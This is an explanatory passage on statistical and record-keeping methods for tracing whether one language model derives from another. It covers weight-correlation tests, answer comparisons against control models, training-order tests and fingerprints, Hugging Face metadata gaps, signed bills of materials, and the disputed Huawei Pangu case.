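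The researchers also trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights. The p-values from the two main tests ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so the shared training data didn't cause a false alarm. This is a major advantage over comparing the models' answers.

The p-value is valid even if the tester knows nothing about how the other company trained its model. But this version of the test requires both models to have the same architecture, and deliberate changes to the weights can hide a relationship from it. A second version pairs the units twice, using two different sets of weights or signals, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results for the 141 independent model pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for independent models should be.

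The second version also works on parts of models. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B the layers of Llama 3.2 1B came from, although Spanner couldn't connect Llama 3.2 1B with its parent. In important cases, investigators who find a large Spanner distance should therefore run a layer-by-layer test before concluding the models are unrelated.

### Comparing answers with unrelated models

If a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders can compare only its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ask whether the suspect agrees with its supposed parent more often than with unrelated control models:

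1. Choose control models that do similar work to the supposed parent but are certainly not ancestors of the suspect.
2. Send every model the same *T* short random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
3. Count how often the suspect's most likely next token is the same as the supposed parent's, and how often it is the same as each control's.
4. For each control, test whether the match rate with the parent is significantly higher.
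5. Conclude that the suspect is derived only if it passes all the tests.

If the match rate is *μ* with the parent and *μ*ᵢ with control *i*, and *m* is the average of the two, the usual z-score is

*z* = (*μ* − *μ*ᵢ) / √(2*m*(1 − *m*) / *T*).

Running several tests increases the chance of a false positive, so the limits are stricter for the smaller p-values. With three controls and an overall limit of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2, and the largest at most 0.05. (This is the Holm-Bonferroni method.)

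Suppose that a suspect gives the same token as the supposed parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts.

| Control model | Matches with the suspect | *z* | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 5.11 | 0.0000002 | 0.017 |
| B | 350 | 3.22 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |
| C | 375 | 2.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are within their limits, so the test classifies the model as derived. With the same match rates on only 500 prompts, the p-value for control C would be 0.07, and there would be too little evidence for that result. The formula assumes the match rates come from separate prompts, but the models answer the same prompts and probably tend to agree on the same ones, so the p-values are likely somewhat too high.

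A positive result shows only that the suspect resembles the supposed parent more than it resembles these controls. If all the controls are general models and both the suspect and the supposed parent specialize in code, that shared specialty may produce a positive result even without descent. The test can also miss real descent if one of the controls descends from the supposed parent.

Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on two collections from Hugging Face. One had 100 derived models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had 383 smaller ones. The candidate parents were all the pretrained models in the collection, 10 in the first and 57 in the second. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships.

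In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of relationships found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reported relationships that were correct from 95% to 92%. A larger sample makes even slight similarities statistically significant, including those that have nothing to do with descent. Using 500 prompts on which the known models tended to disagree gave about the same accuracy as using 3,000 random ones.

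Too few controls can make the test unreliable. With four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the positive results were correct in the first collection and fewer than 10% in the second, which included more specialised models. A tester who knows what the suspect model specialises in can choose controls with the same specialism.

Even good controls can't make comparing answers a reliable test of descent. Zhu and colleagues found that two independently trained models predicted text more like Llama 2 than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Comparing behaviour is therefore better for choosing models to investigate than for proving descent.

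### Traces that only the developer can test

A developer may know the order of its model's training examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order as a natural fingerprint. Models memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning.

The developer takes a random sample of training examples and measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each. Subtracting an unrelated model's score for the same example removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts. The developer then tests whether the adjusted scores are higher for examples that came later in the training order. Because the developer randomly shuffled the data, an independent model should show no such trend, whatever it was trained on.

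The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of *r* over *n* examples is about *r*√*n* standard deviations above zero. With *r* = 0.01, 10,000 examples give one standard deviation and a p-value of about 0.16, while a million examples give ten standard deviations and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. All but six had p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting the original training text. The test still works when an API returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from the answers.

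A positive result also gives some evidence of which model descends from the other. A model finished before the developer shuffled the data can't reflect the shuffled order, so a positive result rules out the suspect being the model the developer started from.

The task is much harder when only the suspect model's text is available, as with posts from a social media account. One method searches the text for phrases from the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from later batches. On text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and reached 0.002 only with 6.4 million. Another method retrains the last part of the model on reshuffled data and compares how well each version predicts the text. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it gave a median p-value of 0.0014 with just 640 tokens, but few developers could afford the retraining.

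The order test requires no change to the model, but outsiders can't check the result unless the developer reveals some of the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of that data, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

A planted fingerprint is easier to check. Before release, the developer trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts, and later sends those prompts to the suspect model. Suppose there are ten prompts and an unrelated model would give each planted answer one time in 1,000. The chance of at least three planted answers is then about one in eight million, so the fingerprint could still be convincing after fine-tuning had erased most of it. But the developer has to plan ahead and alter the model, and revealing the prompts as proof makes them less useful for later cases. A fingerprint may also fade when people modify the model,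 as the weight marks described earlier may.

### Evidence of descent by data

The distances in the first table show why similar answers are poor evidence of distillation. The students' median distance from their teachers was 0.99, while their base models' had been only 0.80 before distillation. With only seven such groups, the difference may be due to chance, but PhyloLM clearly didn't detect the distillation. Independent models from the same company were closer to each other than the teachers were to either the students or the base models.

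Output such as "I am ChatGPT" or "I am Claude" is also weak evidence that a model descends from the model named. Web pages contain many copied chatbot conversations, so a model can learn such sentences from an ordinary web crawl even if its developer never used the other company's service.

Account logs and inherited watermarks are more useful together. Logs can show that a customer bought millions of answers on subjects useful for training, but not what the customer did with them. An inherited watermark can supply some of that missing evidence by showing that marked text reached a model's training data, although it can't show how the text got there. A provider that publicly accuses a competitor of distillation should ideally have both. If the competitor learned only from the provider's scores, the provider would need a mark in those scores, like the one Li and colleagues tested.

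### Parent records on Hugging Face

Before running any test, an investigator can check which parent model the uploader declared. Hugging Face has a base-model field for this, but it is often blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the field filled in for 29.6% of 1.92 million models, and a training dataset named for only 7.1%. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models have a declared parent.

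Some of the remaining 70% are models trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. But a blank field doesn't distinguish "no parent" from "not stated", and blank provenance fields in datasets are similarly ambiguous. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), more than half of the entries for reuse method are also empty, so it is often unclear whether a model is a fine-tune, merge or quantisation of its parent.

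The base model's missing name is sometimes in the model card, a page of free text that describes the model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases with a known base model, after removing the structured fields. A program that only collected the model names in each card found the right one in 54.3% of cases. Many models don't have a card, although estimates differ widely. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues say over 60% have no documentation.

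Guessing a model's parent from similar metadata is risky. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to have more similar metadata than a parent and its child. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish and reuse models and found that undocumented base models were among the most serious obstacles to tracing lineage.

Declared parents can also be wrong. Ritch compared 101 entries with the models' weights and found two models that appeared unrelated to their listed parents. One is a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter parent, so pruning might explain the large distance. In several other cases, the listed parent was related but another model was much closer. For example, eight training runs listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, at a distance of 0.287, but were only 0.003 to 0.004 from the base version. Ritch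 does not go as far as calling these entries errors. The models were not a random sample, so the results don't give an error rate for the whole site.

Official documentation can also be wrong. The training-order test indicated (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its name and description. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so the error could affect their conclusions.

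### Signed records for models and datasets

An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and licence, in a standard machine-readable format. A list can follow the format and still be incomplete or false. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated such lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every list had the required structure, but much of the information about the models was missing because the software that generated the lists could only copy what the uploaders had provided.

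A stronger approach is to create the record during training and sign it. Erfan and colleagues describe several systems that do this. AIBoMGen records the datasets, software environment and relevant hashes, then signs the record. Atlas and Laminator also use secure hardware, so a buyer doesn't have to rely entirely on the developer's word about what ran. Atlas adds a transparency log, which makes later changes to the records easier to notice.

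To prove descent by weights, a record has to contain the hashes of both the starting and the finished weights. If model C's record contains the hash of model B, and B's record contains the hash of model A, anyone with the three files can check the chain. As with Content Credentials, a signer could still have lied unless secure hardware confirms the record.

The chain ends when someone modifies the model without creating a new record. Even converting the weights to 4 bits changes the hash, although the model behaves almost as before. Comparing the weights could then link the copy back to its signed parent, just as a soft binding links a resized picture back to its manifest.

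Dataset records are limited in a different way, because a hash identifies the exact file a developer used but not who wrote the text in it. If a company saved answers from a competitor's model to a file and trained on them, the training record could be accurate and still not show the distillation. To show it, the records would also have to trace the answers in the dataset back to the API that generated them.

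### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. HonestAGI alleged "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continues training it.

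The main evidence came from the models' weights. zhangxinyue (2025) reports a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameter distributions. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (HonestAGI, 2025) found similar patterns in the feed-forward layers and called the probability that they arose independently "extremely low". Two Qwen models used for comparison had substantially different feed-forward patterns.

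That comparison shows that independent models don't always reach such close similarity, but one pair isn't enough to establish how often they do. A correlation between distributions is also less specific than Zhu and colleagues' test, because two layers can have similar distributions of values even if none of their individual units match.

HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but it doesn't show that Huawei copied weights.

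Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. The use of Ascend chips doesn't disprove the accusation, because a developer could also continue training a Qwen model on them.

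The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remains. Neither its deletion nor Huawei's denial shows whether the claim is true. Huawei had open-sourced the model on 30 June, so others can check the claim with better tests. The second version of Zhu and colleagues' test handles different architectures, and Spanner can include all of a model's experts.

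The evidence about Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is much stronger. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that it derives from Llama 2 70B, using a test whose p-value has a definite meaning. The p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. The same test gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 when they compared Llama 2 with two other 70-billion-parameter models of the same architecture, so the shared architecture is unlikely to have caused the Miqu result.

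### Choosing a test

| Question | Access needed | Suitable test | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this open model contain another model's weights? | Both models' weights | Zhu and colleagues' independence tests | Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely, but deliberate changes may hide a relationship from the simpler version |
| Which of many open models is the closest relative? | All the models' weights | Spanner | The parent may be missing from the collection, or pruning or long training may have hidden it |
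| Does a closed service use a version of a known model? | APIs for the suspect, the supposed parent and suitable controls | Nikolić and colleagues' comparison of answers | There may be too few prompts, too much fine-tuning or a related model among the controls |
| Does a closed service use a version of the tester's own model? | The suspect's API and the order of the training data | Kuditipudi and colleagues' order test | The sample may be too small, or later training may have weakened the trace |
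| Does a suspect contain a planted fingerprint? | The suspect's API and the secret prompts | Count the planted answers | Later changes may have erased the fingerprint |
| Did a model learn from another model's text? | The watermark key, and the student's weights or API | Inherited-watermark test | The text may have been unmarked, heavily edited or too small a share of the training data |
| Is the declared chain of models intact? | Signed records and the files they describe | Check every signature and hash | A missing record leaves the origin unknown; a different hash means that the file has changed, possibly only through compression |
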